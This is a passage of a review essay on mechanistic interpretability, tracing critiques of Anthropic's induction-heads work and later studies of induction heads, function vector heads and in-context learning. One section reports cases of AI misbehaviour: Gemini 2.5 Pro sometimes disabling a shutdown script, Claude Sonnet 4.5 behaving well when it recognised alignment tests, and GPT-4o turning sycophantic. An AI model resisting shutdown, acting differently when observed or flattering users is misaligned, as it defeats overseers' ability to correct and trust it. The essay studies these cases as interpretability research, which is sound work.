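Details in two other posts make the Anthropic papers unlikely targets. Elhage and colleagues chose not to study the residual stream directly and preferred their own approach over probing, so Andreas can hardly have meant them. Neither paper used autoencoders, and Ravfogel's post fits work from 2023, when several groups, including one at Anthropic, trained sparse autoencoders to split a model's activity into more readable parts. Artzi's remark was about what word vectors capture. Elhage and colleagues had cited a 2014 result on that subject by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, the two researchers whose example Artzi recalled. Saxon blamed a whole community and the policies that he thought had driven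 people away from it.

A pseudonymous user criticized Anthropic by name that year for failing to ground its interpretability research in established subjects such as compressed sensing, which is a way to recover a signal from few measurements when most of the signal's parts are zero. Compressed sensing is clearly relevant to how a network might pack many features into few neurons, but it has very little to do with induction heads.

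These posts are good evidence that NLP researchers felt ignored in 2023, but they provide no evidence that those researchers thought induction heads were not a new finding.

### The charge of reinvention from within

Stephen Casper made a similar case in 2023 from inside the AI safety community. He had recently helped write a survey of interpretability research with 21 subsections. One was about circuits, and only four drew significantly on work by safety researchers. He had often heard people advise newcomers to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature, and he thought this led the community to reinvent, reframe or rename others' work.

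Casper's first example was program synthesis, in which a computer has to write a program that fits a description or a set of examples. A researcher who reverse engineers a network must first think of a program the network might be running and then test that guess. Casper argued that the first step is the hard one and amounts to program synthesis, an established field known to struggle with large problems. He said circuits researchers had managed this step by hand because they chose simple cases, and he used the same point to attack toy models.

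Casper spent longer on entangled representations, whose study he dated to 2012. Circuits researchers call a neuron "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated things, and use "superposition" for the idea that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. Casper found both of these newer terms in a 2016 paper on word vectors. Two groups were working on the same problem under different names. He acknowledged that Anthropic's later work on superposition discussed the older research much more thoroughly.

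Casper's criticism applies to the research on neurons that came before and after the two Anthropic papers, and to some of the safety community's other projects. His main examples did not include induction heads or the path expansion.

Several people who replied to Casper agreed that the community read too little, while others defended it. One thought the link to program synthesis was worth pursuing but that "reinvention" was far too strong a word. Another downvoted the post, mainly because they believed that reframing and reinventing things is valuable and that Casper had attacked a weak version of the case for it. Casper replied that he did not know of a strong version and asked to hear one.

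The path expansion is a fairly good example of how going over known mathematics with a new question can produce something new. Dong and colleagues and Elhage and colleagues wrote down the same equation within a year of each other. Elhage and colleagues wanted to interpret its individual terms, so they extended it to the vocabulary and the attention scores, and found a mechanism that could not be seen in the earlier form. This does not excuse giving new names to old ideas, which mostly makes the older work harder to find. Elhage and colleagues helped by saying where the equation had appeared before.

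One of the replies supporting Casper suggested that causal scrubbing, the best-known test of induction heads, was another case of duplicated effort. Redwood released causal scrubbing in late 2022, but Atticus Geiger and colleagues had been applying a related theory, causal abstraction, to neural networks since 2020. Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a simple model faithfully represents a complicated one. They match the parts of the simple model to parts of the network, intervene on both, and check whether the effects agree. Causal scrubbing likewise involves matching a diagram to a network and then intervening on the network.

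The commenter had not looked closely and offered this only as a possibility, but Geiger's later work supports it fairly well by placing both methods within one theory. The overlap does not affect Redwood's findings about induction heads. Redwood had complained that the field had no standard way to test an explanation, though, and it could have started from an existing theory of how to do so.

### What "mechanistic" came to mean

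Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, and compared it to the work of a programmer who turns a compiled program back into readable source code. Olsson and colleagues described it in a footnote as one part of interpretability, which differs from the rest in trying to characterise a network's internal circuitry systematically. By 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe could distinguish four uses of the term:

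- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network;
- any research that describes a network's internals;
- any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community;
- any interpretability research at all, especially on language models.

The account of induction heads fits all four uses of the label, while much other work fits only some. The third use depends entirely on who wrote the paper. Andreas remarked in 2024 that the distinction seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network". By then, many NLP researchers had adopted the label themselves, which Saphra and Wiegreffe attributed to the students, money and free pizza it attracted.

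The term "mechanistic interpretability" has since come to cover earlier work. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) credits mechanistic interpretability with the finding that particular heads specialise in grammatical relations, and cites Clark and colleagues for it. Elhage and colleagues had tried to distinguish their own work from studies of that kind.

In 2026, AI safety researchers commonly use "mech interp" for any method that looks at a model's weights or activations to understand, explain or predict what it does. One researcher thought it perverse to count linear probes, which need not reveal any mechanism. Another replied that people do use the term that way, citing the posters at that year's ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Researchers now call the original project of reverse engineering a network "ambitious mech interp". People who wrote in 2022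 that mechanistic interpretability might expose a deceptive model probably meant this harder project.

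## The objection that toy models teach little about real ones

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, complained that safety researchers who hoped to find faults in powerful AI systems kept studying small networks and easy tasks. He named both Anthropic papers, and he doubted that successes on such problems would carry over to powerful systems.

Casper granted that all the work he discussed made a fairly compelling case for its mechanistic hypotheses. He also thanked Neel Nanda for correcting an earlier draft's mistake about the arguments of the induction-heads paper.

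His argument about toy models has four steps:

1. Researchers picked tasks for which a person could easily guess the mechanism.
2. If a person can write a program that solves a problem, nobody needs deep learning for it. People use neural networks on problems they cannot program a solution to.
3. Failures of advanced AI systems in high-stakes settings will therefore not come from trivial mechanisms.
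4. So explaining networks on toy tasks does little to prepare researchers for the failures that matter.

Casper pointed out that a two-state machine can do what an induction head does. It either finds a match and returns the next token, or finds none and moves back one place. He put results on two other networks in the same class: a one-layer transformer that does modular addition and an image network that detects curves. The image network builds edges from pixels and curves from edges, as most people would have guessed.

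He wanted exploratory work to continue, but thought it should stop taking most of the field's effort.

### Casper's other charges

In the same post, Casper accused the field of cherry-picking its examples, depending on human labour and producing nothing that engineers would choose to use, but said that not every charge applied to every paper.

The cherry-picking charge is mainly about earlier work on image networks. Chris Olah and others had used clear pictures to illustrate what neurons respond to, and Casper found that randomly chosen pictures of the same kind were much harder to interpret. The charge applies poorly to the Framework paper, which linked to unselected results. It applies in part to the three hand-picked heads in the induction-heads paper, although Olsson and colleagues used those only to make their hypothesis plausible.

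The criticism about labour applies to both papers. In their statement of contributions, Elhage and colleagues credit Catherine Olsson with carefully characterising dozens of neurons and attention heads, which nobody could do for every head of a large model.

Neither paper offered a tool for finding or fixing faults, so the charge about usefulness also applies. Casper also said that the field had produced few useful new architectures. He wrote this about two months after the release of H3, a language model design whose creators credited the induction-heads paper as an inspiration. One design doesn't contradict his claim, but it came from the kind of research he doubted.

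### Did the researchers pick an easy task?

The first step of the argument misdescribes the two Anthropic papers. Someone who trains a network to do modular addition knows the task beforehand. Elhage and colleagues chose models that were easy to study, but they trained them on ordinary text and did not choose induction as the task. They measured which heads read from which others, and then worked out what the connected heads did. They used repeated random tokens afterwards to test their guess.

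Elhage and colleagues mention that experiments on large models also informed their framework, although all the main examples in their paper are small models.

A weaker version of Casper's point holds. The researchers had also looked at neurons, but they wrote about attention heads because they made progress there sooner. Readers therefore saw the parts of a transformer that were easiest to understand, which may not be typical.

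The full criticism applies much better to a 2022 study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to the study, the model finds all the names, discards any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. Casper tried a story in which Alice tells Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates. Bob then gives roller skates to someone, and the model has to supply the name. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the rule picks Alice. GPT-2 small correctly picks Charlie, so it must use another method that the published circuit leaves out.

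Casper wanted researchers to explain how they had selected their tasks. He also challenged other people to recover the rule he had used to label the training data of two small networks. He admitted that these were toy problems too, but the people solving them had not chosen them.

### Simple parts of complicated models

The idea that problems with simple solutions do not need neural networks is older than Casper's post. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) quote Geoffrey Hinton making the same point in 2018. Hinton said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

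The second step of Casper's argument is plausible for a whole task but not for its parts. Nobody can write a program that predicts text as well as GPT-3, but such a program might still contain many routines that a person could write, just as large commercial software contains some code for sorting lists. Induction is one such routine. It would be silly to train a network only to do induction, but networks learn it when they are trained to predict text. Casper's second step is therefore a reason to expect that much of what powerful models do will not be simple, but it does not rule out finding simple mechanisms in them.

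Hendrycks and Hiscott develop that reason. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, but a person can only work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph captured the model's behaviour, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. A short explanation has to leave things out, mostly rare cases, where safety problems often arise.

That is a strong argument against hoping for a complete and readable explanation of a large model. It is much weaker against partial explanations, because a correct account of one attention head does not imply that anyone could shrink the rest of the network. Still, Redwood Research's tests give Hendrycks and Hiscott some support, because the standard account of induction needed several amendments even in a model with only sixteen heads.

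### Do dangerous failures have complicated causes?

In 2023, Casper had little evidence for his third step because few models had yet behaved in ways that worried safety researchers. By 2025 researchers had some cases to study, and a few had surprisingly simple explanations.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes two cases. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a list of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

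The second case is about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. A team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a vector that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that vector from the model's internal state, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

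These cases count against the claim that failures in advanced systems will always have complicated causes. But they do little to support the study of small models, because nobody traced a circuit in either case, and in the first the researchers did not look inside the model. There is also a selection effect, because a failure with a simple cause is easier to explain and so more likely to be reported. Casper was most concerned about failures that only a rare input would trigger, and these two cases provide little evidence about those.

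Christopher Potts, who defends interpretability research, gives an example less favourable to it in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). In 2025 GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. Potts would have liked interpretability to play a meaningful role.

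### What carries over from a small model

The usual defence of toy problems is that they have often produced useful theory in other sciences. Physicists can solve the equations for a hydrogen atom exactly but have to approximate for helium and everything heavier. Chemists nevertheless describe these heavier atoms with the orbitals that physicists worked out for hydrogen. On this view, the Framework paper needed to supply concepts that would still apply to large models, but it did not have to explain those models.

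Elhage and colleagues wanted to find simple patterns in the simplest possible models and then look for the same patterns in larger ones. They described their paper as a foothold.

Casper accepted part of this defence. In May 2023 he told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that engineers benefit from theoretical and exploratory work all the time. But he said people had been making similar promises about the basic science of neural networks since about 2017, and he had not seen any remarkable progress from it. Filan suggested that toy problems also teach researchers what kinds of structure make a network understandable, and that researchers can then try to build networks with that structure. Casper liked the idea, and thought it was a shame that safety researchers did so little work on networks designed to be interpretable.

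Another reply is that the induction-heads paper also studied models well beyond toy size, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Casper wrote that it studied induction heads quite directly in small models but much more indirectly in large ones, mainly through correlations and analogy, plus some interventions that the researchers themselves called weak evidence. His description is fair, so the dispute over this paper is about how good the evidence for large models is.

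The hydrogen analogy works only if the small system has the same kinds of parts as the large one. The Framework paper's models did not, because they had no MLP layers. Its mathematics does extend part of the way. In a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, the input to the neurons is

W_I W_E + Σ A^h ⊗ (W_I W_OV^h W_E)

Here W_I is the matrix through which the neurons read the residual stream. The first term gives the current token's effect on each neuron, and the sum gives the effect of the tokens that each head attends to. The expression is almost the same as the one for a model's output, with W_I in place of W_U. Each neuron then applies a nonlinear function to its input, so one can't multiply through it as one can through an attention head. After the neurons, the calculation is simple again, because W_U times the layer's output weights gives each neuron's effect on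 every possible next token.

A researcher can work out what activates a neuron and what effect the neuron then has, but still has to find out what it represents, which Elhage and colleagues could seldom do. They succeeded mainly with neurons about 5 percent of the way through a model, which often respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

In the same month as Casper's post, Olah added a note to the Framework paper that called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness. The note does not mention Casper, and it mostly lists what others had done since. One group had found strong evidence that typical neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, and Olah was relieved that others besides Anthropic saw this. Anthropic had shown in toy models how a network can store more features than it has neurons. Another team had found a single neuron that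 predicts the word "an". Olah also cited the study of GPT-2 small that Casper criticised, noting that it covered only a narrow range of sentences.

The list shows that the Framework paper gave other researchers plenty to work on. It is weaker evidence that people can learn about large models from small ones, because some of the most important follow-up work also used toy models.

A small model can also mislead researchers about which effects they can safely ignore. In V-composition, one head moves information and a second head moves it again, so the pair acts like an additional "virtual" head. This contributed little in the two-layer model, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads would matter more in large models, partly because there are so many of them. With 12 heads per layer, a two-layer model has 24 heads and 144 possible pairs of heads in different layers. A 96-layer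 model has 48 times as many heads and 4,560 times as many pairs.

Even the labels given to heads in toy models can fit poorly in larger ones. The previous-token heads in Redwood's two-layer models matched their description almost perfectly. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked a head in the 160-million-parameter model Pythia that earlier researchers had also called a previous-token head. Over 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time. The two tests measured different things, but the head in Pythia clearly fits the label much more loosely. Hendrycks and Hiscott report a similar problem with a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed responsible for one task, but these did worse when the format of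 the task changed slightly.

### Can machines do the guessing?

Casper argued that safety researchers who studied mechanisms should give priority only to automating the search for hypotheses, which he thought could rescue the project. He had already called that search the hard part and likened it to program synthesis. Testing a hypothesis seemed more tractable to him, and he gave Filan the example of causal scrubbing. In a comment posted as scasper, he said that overlooking the link to program synthesis had led to "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems".

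Filan pointed out that interpretability researchers can use the network's weights, which gives them more information than someone doing program synthesis has. Casper agreed that this helped in practice, but he knew of no theoretical result that made the problem easier. A commenter on the original post thought that full automation was too high a bar, and that human effort only had to grow far more slowly than the network. If effort grew with the logarithm of the number of parameters, a billion-parameter network would take only 1.5 times as much work as a million-parameter one.

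Casper correctly predicted that automation would become central to interpretability. Researchers first automated the search for the components involved in a behaviour. A 2023 method called ACDC tries removing each connection in a model and keeps those that affect the behaviour, and later methods estimate each connection's importance with less computation. These methods identify the parts involved in a behaviour, but a person still has to explain what each part does.

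By 2026 several groups had AI agents attempting that too. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 84 small transformers with known circuits and asked what each of 163 components did. The agents looked at a component's activity, proposed a role for it, designed an intervention to test the proposed role, and started again if the test failed. The best agent at labeling components chose the right label out of five for 79 percent of them, and the best at naming the overall task got 83 percent right. Describing the components in writing was harder, and no agent averaged more than 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

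The stronger agents usually made sensible guesses. They failed more often at later steps, because their test plans were incomplete, their code would not run or they never settled their hypotheses. Casper expected the reverse, but this doesn't refute him, because the circuits all implement short programs that people had written for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching, and he had said that guessing is easy for tasks like those. Khan and colleagues also tried a natural model, Llama-3-8B, where the best agent correctly explained 8 of the 10 components of a known circuit for adding three numbers, another task that is easy to program.

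Haklay and colleagues, including the NLP researchers Yonatan Belinkov and Jacob Andreas, found further reasons for caution. Their agent did fairly well at reproducing human explanations of six published circuits, one of which had 64 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model. But the language model behind it seemed to have memorized at least one of the published answers and could guess others from superficial clues. The agent did about as well when the researchers gave it a fixed set of results as when it designed its own experiments.

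*Mechanist* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, in which one agent proposes hypotheses and others run experiments and check the results. The first agent searches two databases, one of known mechanisms and one covering other disciplines. If systems like this work well, catalogues of mechanisms from small models could become more valuable, because they could easily test each mechanism on a large model. The evidence so far comes mostly from problems whose answers people already knew or could have written down, so the hard part of Casper's challenge remains open.

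### Whether the work has paid off

Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". They listed techniques that had caused excitement and then disappointed, but did not include induction heads. They preferred to study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach Hendrycks had helped to develop.

Potts replied to this kind of scepticism in August, without naming the sceptics. He gave several examples of interpretability leading to better models. One was the discovery of induction heads, which he said had led to improved state space models such as H3 and a later design called BASED. This is the best evidence that a finding from very small transformers can be useful in engineering. The success is awkward for safety researchers, some of whom had feared exactly this use. Potts said that he could not yet point to a success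 story in safety, and he wanted the field to study problems that matter instead of only toy problems.

Nanda's change of mind is more significant because he co-wrote both Anthropic papers. Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025 and summarized him as thinking that the most ambitious vision for the field was "probably dead". Nanda no longer saw a way to understand advanced models deeply and reliably in time. He still expected partial understanding to be useful, and now saw a high chance of a medium-sized benefit where he had previously seen a low chance of an enormous one.

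Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made the change official around the start of December, and he presented it in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team was disappointed by how little the attempt at full reverse engineering, including its own work, had achieved. Most of the obstacles it listed come from the complexity of large models. For example, models often compensate when a researcher disables one of their parts, which makes the experiment's result hard to interpret. These obstacles support Casper's view that success on small models would not simply scale up.

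The team now judges research by whether it helps with some concrete task on a modern model, which is close to what Casper asked for in 2023. Casper and Nanda were also co-authors, with Sharkey and others, on the survey of open problems published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in September 2025.

Google DeepMind advises people who want to explore freely to avoid toy models and even GPT-2 small, since they could easily spend their time on quirks that do not generalise. It says projects on such models can be great, but holds them to a higher standard, asking for a convincing account of the larger goal and a task that would show progress towards it. The Framework paper alone would have had difficulty meeting that standard. The induction-heads paper comes closer because it made a claim about large models that others could test.

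## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning in large models

The boldest claim in the induction-heads paper was that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. Researchers outside Anthropic began testing this on large models in 2023. Two studies supported the claim, but in 2025 a third found that other heads matter far more when a large model learns a task from examples. The disagreement was partly about what "in-context learning" means.

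### Two measures with one name

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss falls over the course of a text, although they knew that few-shot learning had attracted more attention. They said that loss correlates on average with task performance. Most researchers who later tested their claim on large models measured accuracy on few-shot tasks instead.

An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a model has learned only to copy. By the 500th token of an ordinary text, 30 percent of tokens continue a phrase that has occurred before, and copying lowers the loss on each of these by 1.3 nats. The average loss falls by 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 nats, which is about the in-context learning score that Anthropic reported for real models. But copying can't complete the prompt "Peru: Lima, Kenya: Nairobi, Egypt:", because "Cairo" appears nowhere in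 it.

Model B cannot copy, but it can use the examples to identify the task as naming capitals. This raises its probability for "Cairo" from 0.1 to 0.6, which lowers the loss on that token by ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 nats. If only one token in 500 of ordinary text needs this ability, the average loss falls by less than 0.004 nats. Model B therefore hardly learns from context by Anthropic's score, even though it does better on the few-shot task.

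Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, proposed calling Anthropic's score the "token-loss difference", which avoids the ambiguity.

Another weakness of the score is that a model can improve it by getting worse at the 50th token, because the score subtracts one loss from another. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the non-induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They explained that a model can predict some tokens either in the normal way or from context, so damaging normal prediction leaves more for context to contribute.

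In December 2021, Evan Hubinger was puzzled that the score barely grew with model size. The puzzle arose from the measurement problem. Larger models clearly learn more from their prompts, so he strongly doubted that the constant score fully captured how in-context learning changes with size. He suggested that other phase changes might occur later in training, and wondered whether it would help to think of models as recognising tasks they already know instead of learning new ones.

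Olsson and colleagues got much the same result when they chose other tokens. They suggested that the same improvement is harder for a large model because it starts from a lower loss. For example, a drop of 0.4 nats is 13 percent of a loss of 3.0 nats but 20 percent of a loss of 2.0.

That makes the constant score less odd, but it doesn't explain what Hubinger had observed about larger models. Models A and B suggest a better explanation. If the score mostly reflects copying, which a two-layer model can already do, the abilities that improve with size will hardly affect it.

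### Pruning a model with 66 billion parameters

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, presented at the main ACL conference in July 2023, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues studied OPT-66B, an open counterpart to GPT-3. It has 4,608 attention heads and is five times as large as the largest model in Anthropic's induction-head paper. They estimated each head's importance on 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, by measuring how sensitive the loss was to the head's output.

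They then removed heads 10 percent at a time, starting with the least important. Average accuracy with five examples in the prompt hardly changed until about 70 percent of the heads were gone. They could remove fewer of the MLP layers without much loss of accuracy, about 20 percent when the prompt contained no examples and about 10 percent when it did.

They also tested every head for prefix matching and copying, using the induction-heads paper's tests on repeated random tokens. A small group of heads scored high on both, and these overlapped with the heads that mattered for the tasks. The model kept much of its total prefix-matching score when the least important 20 percent of heads were removed, and the score fell steeply only after more than 40 percent were removed. The total copying score fell steadily from the start, so even unimportant heads could copy.

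Bansal and colleagues thought this reinforced the argument that induction heads do more than literal copying, but they explicitly did not claim a causal link. They never tested the effect of removing the induction heads as a group. Their rankings of heads by importance with five examples in the prompt also correlated almost as well with the rankings for zero examples (0.37 on average) as with those for one example (0.41). Many of the important heads may therefore help with the tasks in general rather than help the model learn from examples.

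### Removing the induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova ran the missing experiment in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, released in July 2024 and published in the Findings of the ACL's North American chapter in April 2025. They removed the 1 or 3 percent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In Llama, that is about 10 or 31 of 1,024 heads. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers, so that any difference in effect could not be due to those layers being more important than others.

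Most of their tasks used meaningless labels, so a model could infer the right answer only from the examples. In the repetition task, a sequence such as "X H X H" has the label "Foo" and a random sequence has the label "Bar". In a word task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". Without examples, both models scored at chance on the two-label tasks, about 50 percent. The accuracies below are for ten examples.

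| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, recursion (such as "V D D D") | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Llama, fruit and animal | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
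| InternLM2, fruit and animal | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

The word task is a good test of the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues had proposed. If the question was about "mango shark", for example, no example paired mango with another animal, so a model could not succeed by finding the same fruit and copying its label. Removing 3 percent of the induction heads still lowered Llama's score on this task by 30 points, though InternLM2's fell by only 6.5.

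Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved a model's accuracy on ordinary NLP tasks, compared with no examples. For judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1 percent of the induction heads cut Llama's improvement by 63.8 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for random heads. For judging whether a film review is positive, it cut the improvement by 113 percent, so the model did worse with examples than without them. Hate speech detection was an exception, as removing induction heads hurt Llama no more than removing random ones. They left out one task for Llama and two for InternLM2 because examples did not help the intact model.

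They then left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Induction heads rely on this kind of attention. With 3 percent of the heads restricted, Llama scored 58.7 percent on the repetition task, not far above the 51.5 percent it scored with those heads removed. InternLM2 scored 61.2 percent, which was lower than its score with the heads removed.

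These results are strong evidence that heads with high induction scores matter for learning from examples. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledged that they had not tested whether other mechanisms also matter.

### Heads that encode the task

The main rival explanation is the function vector, described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, October 2023). A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as giving a word's antonym. Researchers compute it from the outputs of certain attention heads while the model processes examples of the task. If they add the vector to the model's internal state during a prompt without antonyms, the model can start producing them. The vector therefore seems to represent the task rather than any particular answer.

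The heads that supply the vector are called function vector heads, and researchers find them by intervention:

1. They run the model on many correct prompts for one task and average the head's output.
2. They spoil the prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that "hot: cold" might become "hot: small".
3. They run the model on a spoiled prompt, replace the head's output with the average from the correct prompts, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.

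If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the head scores 0.10 on that prompt. A high score means that the rest of the network uses the head's output to determine which task to perform.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2 percent of heads on each score had no overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. But the scores were related. In most models, the typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the typical induction head ranked equally high for function vectors. Researchers who remove more than a few percent of a model's heads, starting with the highest induction scores, will therefore soon remove function vector heads too.

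In their main experiment, Yin and Steinhardt removed 1 to 20 percent of heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing heads chosen by induction score alone reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, much as Crosbie and Shutova had found. But when they spared the top 2 percent of function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random ones.

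In the reverse experiment, by contrast, removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads did serious damage. Removing either kind of head had similar effects in the smallest model, but the difference grew with model size. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning had depended on extrapolating from small models, and this result is a good reason to distrust that extrapolation.

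The ranking was reversed for the token-loss difference, where induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models larger than 345 million parameters. Their lead shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that the choice of measure was the main reason their results seemed to contradict earlier work. This difference between the measures also helps explain Hubinger's puzzle, because function vector heads, which become more important to few-shot learning in larger models, have less influence on the score that stayed constant.

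### Why the ablation studies disagree

The overlap between induction heads and function vector heads probably explains much of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. They did not exclude function vector heads from removal, so some of the heads they removed may have mattered because they encoded the task. The choice of measure can't explain the disagreement, since they also counted right answers.

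Their experiment with restricted attention may not answer this objection, even though it interfered only with the induction pattern. In a few-shot prompt, that pattern leads from the last colon back to the labels that followed earlier colons. Todd and colleagues had found that function vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Some of these heads show no induction on repeated random tokens. Blocking attention to the labels would therefore disable both kinds of head.

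The tasks also differed. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" appear in the prompt, so a head can copy the right one. Yin and Steinhardt took many of their tasks from the function-vector research, where the answer often has to come from what the model learned in training. Induction could easily matter more for choosing among labels than for naming a capital that isn't in the prompt.

The ablation method may also have contributed. Both teams replaced a head's output with an average, which Crosbie and Shutova computed from ordinary sentences and Yin and Steinhardt from few-shot prompts. If a head's output always indicates that the text is a list of questions and answers, an average over few-shot prompts preserves this information, while an average over ordinary sentences removes it. Crosbie and Shutova's ablations may therefore have disrupted the model more. Yin and Steinhardt got similar results when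 they set outputs to zero or swapped in the output of another head, so their conclusion does not seem to depend on the method.

Leaving the function vector heads in place has a drawback, though. Some of them may also perform induction, and the experiment doesn't measure what those heads contribute through induction. Yin and Steinhardt showed that large models can do without heads that perform induction and little else, which doesn't quite establish that the models can do without induction.

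### Heads that change role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked how the two kinds of head develop, using eight training checkpoints from each of seven models in the Pythia family, an open series from EleutherAI. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads only at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose, but no function vector head turned into an induction head.

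Few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared and kept improving long afterwards. Hubinger had guessed roughly this, except that the later improvement was gradual rather than another sudden jump.

Yin and Steinhardt offered two conjectures. The first was that induction gives a model a simple way to learn from context until the better function vector mechanism replaces it. They thought this explained the order of events well, but not why some function vector heads never had high induction scores. The second was that function vector heads combine induction with something else, and that their induction scores fall only because they also attend to other things. If so, heads that do little induction should matter less, but removing them did a lot of damage.

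Even if a function vector head began as an induction head, that does not show that the model needed the earlier stage. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still developed. Nine months later, another team published a closely related experiment.

### Training a model without the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model with a billion parameters so that copying never paid. They called the method HAPAX, after hapax legomenon, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The method ignores the model's loss on token x_j whenever the same pair of tokens has occurred earlier in the text, that is, when

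(x_{i−1}, x_i) = (x_{j−1}, x_j) for some i < j

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" twice and then "Mrs Potter". The second "Dursley" does not count, so the model gains nothing by copying it. "Potter" does count, because "Mrs Potter" is a new pair, and a model that copies "Dursley" there is penalized. The method therefore removes the reward for correct copying but keeps the penalty for incorrect copying.

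About 32 percent of the training tokens did not count, which shows how repetitive ordinary text is. To check that the results were not due to the smaller training signal, the team trained another model with the same number of tokens masked at random. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence with 93.7 percent accuracy, the random-mask model with 93.5 percent, and the HAPAX model with 13.3 percent.

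Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 tasks that require something other than copying, such as translating a word. The HAPAX model averaged 19.5 percent and the ordinary model 20.6. Some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one can also appear among the examples. When the team removed such examples, the ordinary model fell to 15.1 percent and the HAPAX model rose to 22.1.

The change was largest on three tasks about whole sentences, where the ordinary model's accuracy dropped from 39.2 to 4.7 percent, so most of its apparent success had come from repeating answers it had been shown. This fits Crosbie and Shutova's finding that induction heads matter for tasks with a few fixed labels. Copying can raise few-shot accuracy, and researchers have to look at the answers to know by how much.

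The phase change disappeared in the HAPAX model. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached prefix-matching scores above 80 percent, many of them suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one did, and it developed gradually. Six of that model's ten highest-scoring heads made the repeated token less likely. Yet both models learned to do the non-copying tasks at about the same time, and function vector heads still developed and mattered.

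This is strong evidence against the idea that large models need the phase change before they can learn other kinds of task from context. Induction could still play a smaller role, because one strong head and several weak ones remained. In a stricter version, the team also ignored pairs of similar tokens, so that 52.5 percent of the training tokens did not count. This model copied even less and usually scored below the ordinary model on the standard tests. When the answers were not among the examples, however, it scored higher in 16 of the 26 comparisons that showed a clear difference.

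All of these models are weak by current standards, and with an average near 20 percent, there may be many abilities that none of them had. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. More demanding kinds of in-context learning might still depend on strong induction heads.

Sabry and Belz (2025) had tried the opposite intervention two months earlier, in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They added sequences of 20 random tokens, each sequence followed by a copy of itself, to the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. At first they inserted one before about half of the training texts, then gradually reduced that share to zero.

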